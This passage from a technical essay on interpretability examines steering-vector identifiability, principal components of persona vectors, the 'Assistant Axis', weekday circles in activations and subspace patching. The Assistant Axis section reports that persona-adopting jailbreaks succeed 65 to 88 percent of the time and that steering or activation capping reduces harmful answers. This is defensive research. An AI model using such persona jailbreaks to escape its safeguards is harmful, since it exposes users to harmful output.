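The argument is also local, because a Jacobian describes only very small changes. *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* gives the example of c³, which has a derivative of zero at c = 0 even though different values of c always give different outputs, so a zero derivative doesn't imply non-identifiability. *Bounding the Null Space* (2026), a study of groundwater models, makes the related point that in a nonlinear system the equivalent solutions lie along a curve, and a null-space vector is only a tangent to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath adopt a formal definition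 of equivalence that requires identical outputs at every steering strength, but their proof establishes equality only to first order.

### Different prompts have different null spaces

Researchers use a steering vector on many prompts, and the Jacobian varies from one prompt to another. The added vector n must therefore lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another:

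J(x₁) = (1 0 0) and J(x₂) = (0 1 0).

The first null space is the plane of all vectors (0, b, c), and the second is the plane of all vectors (a, 0, c). They share only the line of vectors (0, 0, c). Adding (0, 5, 0) leaves the output for the first prompt unchanged but changes the output for the second by 5. If the output for a third prompt depends on the third coordinate, only the zero vector is in all three null spaces.

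The main proof treats the null space as the same for every prompt. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath correctly state that the relevant set is the intersection of the prompts' null spaces, and that no amount of output data can determine the component of v within it. They then assume that this intersection is large because all prompts "probe the same effective output subspace". In their example, every prompt measures the same 139 of Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048 dimensions. But if each Jacobian had rank 139 and the dimensions differed between prompts, as few as 15 prompts could reduce the intersection to zero, since 15 × 139 = 2,085.

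Some models do have a shared null direction. In GPT-2, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before each block and before the final output, so adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream does not change the output, for any prompt and at any strength. The steering vectors v and v + (1, 1, …, 1) therefore produce exactly the same output, so a steering vector cannot be identified from the outputs.

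Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which rescales the activation without subtracting its mean. At the last layer, this makes the logits insensitive to the activation's length, so the null space for prompt x includes the line through h(x), and only that line if the output matrix has full rank. For example, the null spaces for activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) are then different lines that meet only at zero, so no nonzero vector has zero effect on both prompts. The middle layers might still have directions with little effect on any prompt, but finding out requires measurements.

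### Experiments with random perturbations

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One prompt pair for formality consists of a request for a professional email about the quarter's results and a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. For each trait, they drew a random vector v⊥ perpendicular to the steering vector v and used trait classifiers to compare text generated with v and with v + v⊥.

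They used Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The average d was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other, and they concluded that v and v + v⊥ are equivalent.

However, a random perpendicular vector isn't a null-space vector, and we should expect this result even if the null space is empty. Suppose a trait score depends on the activation h only through w · h, where w is a readout vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random vector is typically about 0.016. If the cosine between w and v is 0.3, a random vector of the same length as v changes the score only about 5 percent as much as v does. Many vectors then have almost the same effect on the trait score but can still affect other parts of the output differently.

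The vector v + v⊥ also contains all of v, so the test measures whether steering still works when noise is added to v. The amount of noise depends on how long v⊥ is relative to v. An earlier version of the paper, with three traits, says that the perturbation was sized so that the new vector was about as long as v. But adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If v has length 10 and the perturbation has length 1, the sum has length 10.05 and its cosine with v is 0.995. Taken literally, the condition allows only small perturbations, which leave the new vector nearly identical to v. In the later version's test on logits, v⊥ is as long as v, so the sum is at 45 degrees to v and 1.41 times as long.

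Comparing two steered models also doesn't establish that steering worked, because Cohen's d would be small even if neither vector affected the trait score. The earlier version reports that v⊥ alone achieved 95 to 100 percent of v's effect. This is hard to reconcile with the null-space explanation, which predicts that v⊥ alone has no effect. One possible reason is that the percentages compare total scores instead of changes from the unsteered model. If the average formality score were 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with v and 0.50 with v⊥, the score with v⊥ would be 96 percent of the score with v even though v⊥ had no effect.

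The earlier version also plotted formality at steering strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for curves that stayed close together as the strength increased, but two flat curves would also pass that test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also changed the topic or genre of the prompts. Most differences between v and v + v⊥ remained small, but on the original kind of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these values to higher variance in the classifiers' scores. But Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance makes it smaller for a given difference.

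### Changes in the logits

The logit test is more informative because it does not depend on a trait classifier and includes the unsteered model. The third column of the table gives the distance between the logits of the unsteered model and those of the model steered by v. The fourth gives the distance between the logits when steering by v and when steering by v + v⊥.

| Model | Trait | Effect of v | Effect of adding v⊥ | Second effect as a share of the first |
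|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 94% |
| Qwen | Sentiment | 67.56 | 62.79 | 93% |
| Qwen | Truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 105% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 53.14 | 52.95 | 100% |
| Qwen | Agreeableness | 75.66 | 64.64 | 85% |
| Llama | Formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 54% |
| Llama | Sentiment | 87.67 | 61.84 | 71% |
| Llama | Truthfulness | 206.04 | 121.33 | 59% |
| Llama | Politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 84% |
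| Llama | Agreeableness | 119.98 | 85.01 | 71% |

If v and v + v⊥ produced the same output, the fourth column would contain values near zero. In Qwen, the perturbation changed the logits about as much as steering did. In Llama, it changed them less, but still more than half as much as steering did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath reach the opposite conclusion because they use a different comparison. They divide the effect of adding v⊥ to v by the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio ranges from 0.47 to 0.73 across all ten cases, and they take values below 1 as confirmation of equivalence. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding the random vector's, while adding v⊥ leaves the effect of v in place. In high dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v shifts the activations 1.41 times as far as adding v⊥ does. A model that responded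 equally to every direction, with no null space, would therefore give a ratio of 1/1.41, or 0.71, which is within the range of 0.67 to 0.73 found for Qwen.

The lower ratios for Llama have a similar explanation. If the effects of v and the random vector are themselves roughly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the effect of replacing one with the other. For formality, √(119.12² + 64.36²) is 135.4, and the measured value is 136.58. The calculation is within about 7 percent of the measured value in nine of the ten cases and within 15 percent in the other. The ratios are therefore low because v affects Llama's logits more than a random vector does, as expected of a steering vector.

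An appendix to the paper offers a more defensible interpretation, comparing the effect of v to a steady wind and the remaining effect of v⊥ to turbulence, which may have similar energy but no consistent direction. This could explain why trait scores hardly change, but under this interpretation the outputs still change.

### What the measured rank describes

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 94 percent of Llama's activation space and 86 percent of Qwen's is null space. They recorded activations on 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, and counted its singular values (the variances along the principal components) above 0.01. The count was 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, depending on the layer.

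The covariance of 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, because subtracting their mean removes one dimension. This calculation would therefore classify at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null, regardless of what the network computes. The classification also depends on the scale of the activations, because the threshold is fixed at 0.01 and multiplying all the activations by 10 multiplies every variance by 100.

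The directions in which activations vary, given by the covariance, need not be the directions that affect the output, given by the Jacobian. Suppose the output is h₁ + 5h₂ and h₂ is always 3. The activations vary only along the first axis, so the covariance has rank 1 and the second axis is in its null space. But adding (0, 1) changes the output by 5, more than adding (1, 0) does. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the covariance ranks as Jacobian ranks.

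The logit results suggest that the dimensions in which activations vary differ from those that later layers respond to. Because v is a difference between activations, it should lie mostly in the dimensions where they vary. If later layers responded only to the 139 dimensions measured in Qwen, and equally to each, a random vector of the same length would have about √(139/2,048), or 26 percent, of v's effect. The same calculation gives 12 percent for Llama. Random vectors actually had 85 to 105 percent of v's effect in Qwen and 54 to 84 percent in Llama.

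The reported fractions also don't follow from the ranks. With a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions, the null fraction would be 0.986 rather than the reported 0.943, and with a rank of 139 in 2,048 dimensions, it would be 0.932 rather than 0.861. All six fractions in the paper equal 1 − rank/1,000, which suggests the calculation used 1,000 instead of the model's width. Correcting this would make the null fractions larger, but they would still be for the wrong matrix.

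### Outputs and activations as evidence

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe their result as applying to researchers with "white-box single-layer access", who can read and change the activations at one layer. They define two vectors as equivalent when nothing observable with this access distinguishes them, but then compare only outputs. Someone who can read the activations can see that h + v and h + v + n are different.

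Researchers normally compute a persona vector v as a difference of means rather than inferring it from outputs, so the null-space argument doesn't affect the calculation. The argument does apply when a researcher asks which vector accounts for a change in behaviour, or takes successful steering as proof that v is the model's own representation of the trait.

The paper also compares vectors from two extraction methods and reports cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32. Different methods can therefore return very different directions for the same trait, but this doesn't show that either method is ambiguous. Each may have a unique solution to a different problem, just as a truth probe's weights differ from the difference of means.

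Vectors that are interchangeable for steering need not be interchangeable for monitoring. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 7) has the same effect on an output that doesn't depend on the third coordinate, but as readouts they give the activation (1, 0, 2) scores of 1 and 15, respectively. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR that is worded almost identically to the paper's, argues that non-identifiability makes monitoring deployed models for drift less reliable. If the monitor uses a difference of means, though, the activations determine the vector. Whether that vector tracks the intended trait depends on the choice of contrast.

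According to the same abstract, identifiability can be recovered under assumptions of statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers. But the later version of the paper lists independence, sparsity and invariance constraints as untested, and reports that the apparent equivalence persists across environments.

### When steering works

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose v is the average of 50 such differences, each of length 1. If the average cosine between them is 0.64, v has a length of about 0.80, and if it is 0.04, v has a length of about 0.24. The average is unique in both cases, but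 in the second it describes few of the individual differences well.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested difference-of-means vectors on 24 groups of concepts and measured how much each vector raised the probability of a target answer. Steering worked when the concept was already aligned with the model's final output matrix. It failed when a nonlinear classifier could detect the concept but the output matrix could not. The paper's explanation is that the output matrix converts the added vector into approximately the same change in logits whatever the prompt. This is some evidence for the shared readout that the null-space argument depends on, but it doesn't imply a large null space, because an output matrix with many more tokens than coordinates can have full rank.

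*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies hallucinations about things that do not exist. It lists large equivalence classes of steering vectors as a limitation, so it tests five variants of the direction for each behaviour. Its main contrast held for every effective variant, although an untested direction could still be an exception.

### Conclusions that hold for the whole equivalence class

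A researcher can measure the ambiguity directly by averaging over prompts:

M = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)].

To first order, adding a vector n changes the logits by an average squared distance of nᵀMn. This is zero only if n lies in the null space for essentially every prompt in the distribution. If it is small but not zero, two steering vectors that differ by n are nearly equivalent, and how many vectors count as equivalent depends on the chosen tolerance. Because steering vectors can be too long for the first-order approximation to hold, the researcher would also need to add the candidate vectors at full strength and compare the logits.

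If this procedure finds a shared null space N, every vector in v + N has the same effect on the output. We can still determine how much v changes the probability of a word, whether it makes the text more formal, and whether two vectors have the same effect, because these results don't depend on which member of v + N we use.

The angle between two traits' vectors does depend on that choice. Suppose N is the third axis, and the vectors for formality and politeness are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a cosine of zero. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both vectors leaves the model's outputs unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.9. Two difference-of-means vectors have a definite cosine in the model's stored coordinates, but behavioural tests alone can't show whether the model represents formality and politeness in similar directions.

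## Principal components of personas and the circle of weekdays

Researchers derive a persona vector from one named trait. To map all the characters that a model can play, they instead collect activations for hundreds of characters and compute the principal components. The data may determine the subspace of the leading components well but leave the individual axes almost arbitrary. The days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, which no single axis could represent.

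### How principal component analysis works

To compute principal components, researchers subtract the mean activation, form the covariance matrix Σ, and find perpendicular unit vectors u with Σu = λu, where λ is the variance of the activations along u. They order these vectors by decreasing λ and keep the first k.

These k components explain a share (λ₁ + … + λ_k)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance.

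The method needs a definition of length because it compares variances along unit vectors. Without the restriction to unit vectors, doubling u would quadruple uᵀΣu, and no vector would maximise it. The method also needs a definition of angle to make the components perpendicular. Yao and colleagues note that a difference of means needs neither definition, because it uses only averaging and subtraction.

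The equation Σu = λu also makes sense only after we fix lengths and angles, because it sets a displacement equal to a multiple of a readout vector. The readout vector is u, which gives the score u · h, and the displacement is Σu, like the pattern that corresponds to a truth probe's weights.

Andy Zou and colleagues applied the method to contrasts in their 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*. They subtract one activation in each pair from the other and take the first principal component of the differences as the direction for the concept. Suppose the differences have mean δ and covariance C. Subtracting the mean of these differences before computing their components would remove δ, which is the difference of means. Varying which member of the pair comes first avoids this, because the differences then average to about zero and their covariance is

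δδᵀ + C.

For δ = (2, 0) and C = diag(1, 3), the sum δδᵀ + C is diag(5, 3), and the first component is (1, 0), the same direction as δ. If the pairs vary more along the second axis, so that C = diag(1, 6), the sum is diag(5, 6) and the first component is (0, 1), perpendicular to δ. The first component and the difference of means agree only when the consistent shift between the members of a pair is large compared with the variation from pair to pair.

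### A stable plane with unstable axes

Suppose the true variances along three perpendicular axes are 5.0, 4.9 and 0.5, with no correlations. The first axis explains 48 percent of the variance, and the first two together explain 95 percent. Now suppose that a sample happens to give a covariance of 0.1 between the first two coordinates instead of zero. The leading axis turns by an angle θ within their plane, where

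tan 2θ = (2 × 0.1)/(5.0 − 4.9) = 2,

so θ is about 32 degrees. The new axes are (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (−0.53, 0.85, 0), and they span exactly the same plane as the old ones.

An error of this size is realistic, because for Gaussian data the sampling error in this covariance has a standard deviation of about 4.95/√n, or 0.1 for about 2,450 activations. With 245,000 activations the typical error is 0.01, which still turns the axis by almost 6 degrees. If the two variances were exactly equal, every direction in the plane would have the same variance, and no amount of data could single one out. When they are only nearly equal, the axis is identifiable, but at realistic sample sizes the sampling error looks much like non-identifiability.

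A theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 limits how far a subspace can turn. Let E be the error in the covariance matrix and ‖E‖ the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. If θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces of the first k components, a convenient form of the bound is

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}).

The bound depends on the gap between the smallest variance the researcher keeps and the largest one left out. In the example, ‖E‖ is 0.1. For the first axis alone, the gap is 5.0 − 4.9 = 0.1 and the bound is 2, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane, the gap is 4.9 − 0.5 = 4.4 and the bound is 0.045, so no error of this size can tilt the plane by more than 2.6 degrees. The error in the example didn't tilt it at all, but a covariance of 0.1 between the second and third coordinates would tilt it by 1.3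 degrees.

The bound covers errors in the covariance matrix but not changes of coordinates, which can change the leading plane as well as the axes within it.

Each component also has an arbitrary sign, since u and −u have the same variance. Software may return either, so two analyses of similar data can produce opposite vectors. The sign doesn't affect the projection onto the component, but adding −u to an activation has the opposite effect to adding u. Researchers therefore choose the sign using outside information, such as a few labelled examples.

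A large variance doesn't imply a large influence on behaviour. Suppose that later layers compute the score 0.1h₁ + 3h₃ from the activations in the example. The first coordinate contributes 0.1² × 5.0 = 0.05 to the variance of the score, and the third contributes 3² × 0.5 = 4.5. Keeping only the first two components would retain 95 percent of the variance in the activations but lose 99 percent of the variance in the score. Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If a model lies in one response out of 1,000 and lying shifts the activation by 5 units, this adds only about 0.025 to the variance.

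### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used principal components to map the characters that three chat models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester and hive, with help from another language model. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses. A language model then judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

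Explaining 70 percent of the variance among these vectors took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The same components explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Subject matter and syntax presumably account for much of the rest.

In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Lu and colleagues also averaged the activations from responses the model gave as its usual self, which they call the Assistant. This average lay close to the evaluator end of the first component but nearer the middle of the others. When they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component ran from traits such as "calm" and "methodical" to ones such as "flippant" and "bitter".

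The three models store activations in different coordinates, so the researchers compared components by correlating the roles' positions along each one. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of the others. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, while Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

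The models could organise personas in the same way and still agree less on the later axes. If two models shared a plane with equal variance in every direction, and one model's axes were rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, the correlations would be only 0.71. A rotation within the plane of the second and third components can't fully explain Gemma's results, because it would lower both correlations equally. A rotation involving more components might. Comparing the spaces spanned by the first ten components would be a better test than comparing axes one by one.

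Lu and colleagues also ran Gemma's responses through its base model, the version before chat training. The first three principal components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the chat model, or angles of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Each role's vector had a cosine above 0.99 between the two models. The principal components may have changed direction more than the personas did, although a large part shared by all the role vectors could also explain the high cosines.

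The order of the components also depends on the list of roles. Suppose each role has an activation at plus or minus 3 along one of two axes. If 60 percent of the roles use the first axis, the variances are 5.4 and 3.6. If 40 percent do, the order reverses. The two components span the same plane for both lists, but "the main way in which personas vary" is a different axis in each.

### The Assistant Axis as a difference of means

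Principal components helped find the Assistant Axis, but the axis itself is a difference of means, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions would have a far smaller cosine, but a cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, with about half of one vector's squared length orthogonal to the other.

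Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of their three models, that component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others, and the default Assistant was not at either end of it.

Steering away from the Assistant along the axis made all three models more likely to claim to be a human or some other character. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist, its answer about its origins changed from being developed by Alibaba to being born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that prompt a model to adopt a harmful persona, which succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time without steering.

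A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ. For a unit vector v, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (4, 3) stays the same. Capping 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful responses less. The rule uses v both as a readout vector, in h · v, and as a displacement, so it also relies on fixed lengths and angles.

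The axis measures harmfulness only indirectly. A response's position along it correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so at least one other direction must distinguish them.

| Claim | What it depends on |
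|---|---|
| 4 to 19 dimensions hold most of the variation between roles | The leading subspace |
| Persona components explain 19 to 34 percent of the variance in ordinary chat | The leading subspace |
| Resemblance to the Assistant is the main way in which personas vary | The first component, and the list of roles |
| Qwen and Llama have an axis from collective to individual characters | The second component |
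| Conversations about therapy or AI consciousness move a model away from the Assistant | The difference of means |
| Capping reduces harmful answers | The difference of means |

Rotating the axes within the leading subspace would not change the claims in the first two rows, and the claims in the last two rows don't use principal components at all. The claims in the remaining two rows each need evidence of a clear gap between the component's variance and those of its neighbours. The close agreement between models on the first component is indirect evidence for such a gap, but the evidence for the second component is weaker.

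### A subspace identified up to rotation

In some problems, the data determine a subspace but cannot determine axes within it even in principle. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, prove a result of this kind. In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The theorem concerns a simplified version in which each task is a linear regression. An input x has mean zero and covariance Λ, and task t assigns it the label

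y = w_t · x + noise, with w_t = Uβ_t.

The r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors shared by all tasks. All the weight vectors w_t therefore lie in one r-dimensional subspace, called the concept subspace, and the r numbers in β_t distinguish one task from another.

The proof averages the product of input and label within each task:

E[xy | t] = Λw_t = ΛUβ_t.

Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ recovers the weight vector w_t, and the weight vectors from enough tasks span the concept subspace. The same conversion between a pattern and a filter applies to truth probes.

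The result requires that the covariance Λ is known and invertible, that the noise is uncorrelated with the input within each task, that the vectors β_t span all r dimensions, and that the researcher knows which task each example came from. Without these task labels, the examples must be pooled, and tasks can cancel out. For example, two tasks with weights w and −w average to zero.

Only the basis remains undetermined. For any rotation or reflection R, replacing U by UR and β_t by Rᵀβ_t gives the same weights w_t. For example, a task with weights (1, 1, 0) has coordinates (1, 1) on the first two axes, but (√2, 0) if those axes are turned by 45 degrees. Tang and colleagues draw β_t from a distribution with the same variance in every direction, so the variance of the weights is 1 along every direction in the subspace and 0 along directions orthogonal to it. Principal components would therefore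 identify the subspace but not a particular basis for it.

The theorem is about regression data, not a transformer's activations, but Tang and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for a low-dimensional task subspace in real models. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as a country and its capital. They then took the directions in layer 30 of 32 that varied most closely with the output vectors of the correct answers. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, met their threshold.

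They then corrupted the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers, and replaced parts of the activation with the same parts from the uncorrupted run. Accuracy was 66.0 percent with good examples and 40.0 percent with corrupted ones. Replacing only the component in a 73-dimensional subspace raised the corrupted accuracy to 60.5 percent, which recovers 78.8 percent of the gap. Replacing everything outside that subspace had no effect. In another test, they inserted activations from a different relation. The answer switched to that relation in 58.8 percent of cases with the learned subspace and 2.3 percent with a random subspace of the same size.

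These results support the idea that a small subspace carries what the model needs to answer, but it may not be a subspace of tasks. In the theorem, 34 tasks span at most 34 dimensions, but the measured subspace has about twice as many. The fit used the output vectors of individual answers near the end of the network, so some of the extra dimensions probably distinguish answers within the same relation, such as Paris and Rome.

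### How researchers found the weekday circle

The days of the week repeat, so a single direction represents them poorly. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, projecting them onto the axis through Monday puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as separate breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. For example, a point on the unit circle with a first coordinate of 1 must have a second coordinate of 0.

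Engels and colleagues used the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders in their search. Two axes can describe a circle, but most points on it need both, and the training penalty discourages using several directions at once. The dictionary is therefore likely to contain many directions spread around the circle, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. They grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result.

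In GPT-2, this gave circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. All three GPT-2 groups ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so keeping only that component would have missed the circle of days.

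Lee and colleagues count the circles as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, along with spirals for numbers in addition problems. Engels and colleagues still call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They dispute only the idea that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Date arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of seven days and seven durations. They did the same for months. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

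| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model is therefore not evidence that the model computes with it.

For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle on which day number a has coordinates

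(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

They then moved the activation to another day's position in the plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

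The fitted map alone would be weak evidence of a circle. Seven points in general position span six dimensions around their mean, so a linear map can be chosen to send them to any seven points in a plane with the same centre, including a circle with the days in scrambled order. Limiting the map to five components removes only a little of this freedom. Stronger evidence is that the calendar order also appears in principal components, which are computed without the day labels, and that interventions on the plane change the answers.

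The plane itself may not be unique, and success at a single layer was not enough to decide between two candidates. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the sparse autoencoder changed the measure of the model's preference for the original answer by −2.01 on average, nearly as much as the plane from the fitted map (−2.58). At layer 6, the same autoencoder plane still had a strong effect (−2.32), while the same fitted plane had almost none (0.029).

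### Whether anything lies between the days

The seven weekday points do not determine a curve, since a circle, a seven-sided polygon and a star can all pass through them. Whether the points in between mean anything is a separate question. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

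Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early-layer activation along it in equal steps. The model's later activations and outputs changed little near each day and quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Part of the pattern came from the weekday names in the output, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those names.

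Other prompts had the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. The first principal component mostly encoded the hour, while the weekdays formed a ring in the second and third. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring. Changing the hour moved an activation around it by at most 6.3 degrees, and adding irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Moving an activation along the ring hardly changed the model's prediction of a train's departure hour, but moving it off the ring, in the direction that separated late hours from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

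Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, nor did nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, whose activations formed seven clusters. These results are consistent with the days lying in a plane in calendar order, but they are evidence against interpreting a position between Monday and Tuesday as Monday night. The evidence is strongest for early layers, because moving activations along the ring near the end of the network had a smoother effect.

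### From a circle to an ellipse

An invertible linear change of coordinates turns a circle into an ellipse. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then doubling the first coordinate moves Monday to (2, 0), Tuesday from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.25, 0.78), and Wednesday from (−0.22, 0.97) to (−0.45, 0.97). Monday and Tuesday are now 32 degrees apart, and Tuesday and Wednesday are 82 degrees apart.

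The days still lie in a plane and keep their cyclic order, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. A reflection can reverse the direction of that order, but it doesn't change which days are neighbours. The uneven angles that Gupta and colleagues measured have definite values in Llama's stored coordinates, but they aren't enough to show that the model treats some pairs of days as closer than others.

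A linear change of coordinates also preserves the arithmetic of weekdays. On the circle, a rotation R by 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees takes every day to the next. After a change of coordinates A, the matrix M = ARA⁻¹ does the same on the ellipse. Applying M seven times returns each day to its starting point, because M⁷ = AR⁷A⁻¹ and R⁷ is the identity. "Add one day" is therefore the same linear operation for every day in either set of coordinates, although on the ellipse it turns different days through different angles.

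## Swapping activations in a subspace and explanations that are not unique

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday plane by changing the part of an activation that lies in it. Researchers use similar interventions to test more detailed explanations, such as the claim that a network compares two inputs and stores the result in a certain subspace. If changing the activation within that subspace changes the output as predicted, they take this as evidence for the explanation. But an intervention can produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

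### Patching part of an activation

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to probe by copying them from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, a technique called activation patching. Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. The base is the input whose run the experimenter changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new values. If their activations are h_b and h_s, and P is the projection onto the subspace, the patched activation is

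h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

For the base (3, 1, 2), the source (5, 4, 0) and the plane of the first two axes, this gives (5, 4, 2). When the subspace is a single line along a unit vector v, the formula becomes

h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b)) v.

As in activation capping, v is used both to read the activation and to shift it. A patch can therefore succeed because one part of v measures the difference between the inputs and another part changes the output.

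### Distributed Alignment Search

To choose the subspace, researchers often use Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method starts from a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables. Their simplest example takes two inputs, stores each in its own variable, and outputs "true" only if both are true. A small network does the same task with two hidden coordinates,

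h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), where 1 stands for "true". In the algorithm, replacing the first variable with its value from the source makes both variables true, so the output becomes "true". In the network, the base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ alone gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54. This is too low, so the output stays "false". Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, high enough for the output to become "true". The network stores the first input along this tilted direction, not in either coordinate.

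Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such patches for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. DAS looks for a subspace that makes this proportion high. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), it learns an orthogonal matrix that rotates the activation, and matches each variable with k of the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to maximise this proportion.

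Geiger and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, in that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They also reached 100 percent on a language task in which the proposed variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they found that the subspace for this variable could be split into separate representations of the two words. The network therefore may not have computed the entailment at that point, even though the algorithm that does so scored 100 percent.

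### An effect through an unused route

Suppose part of a network has two coordinates. The first is 0 when a concept is absent and 1 when it is present, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 for every input. The concept reaches the output by some other route, and this part of the network contributes nothing.

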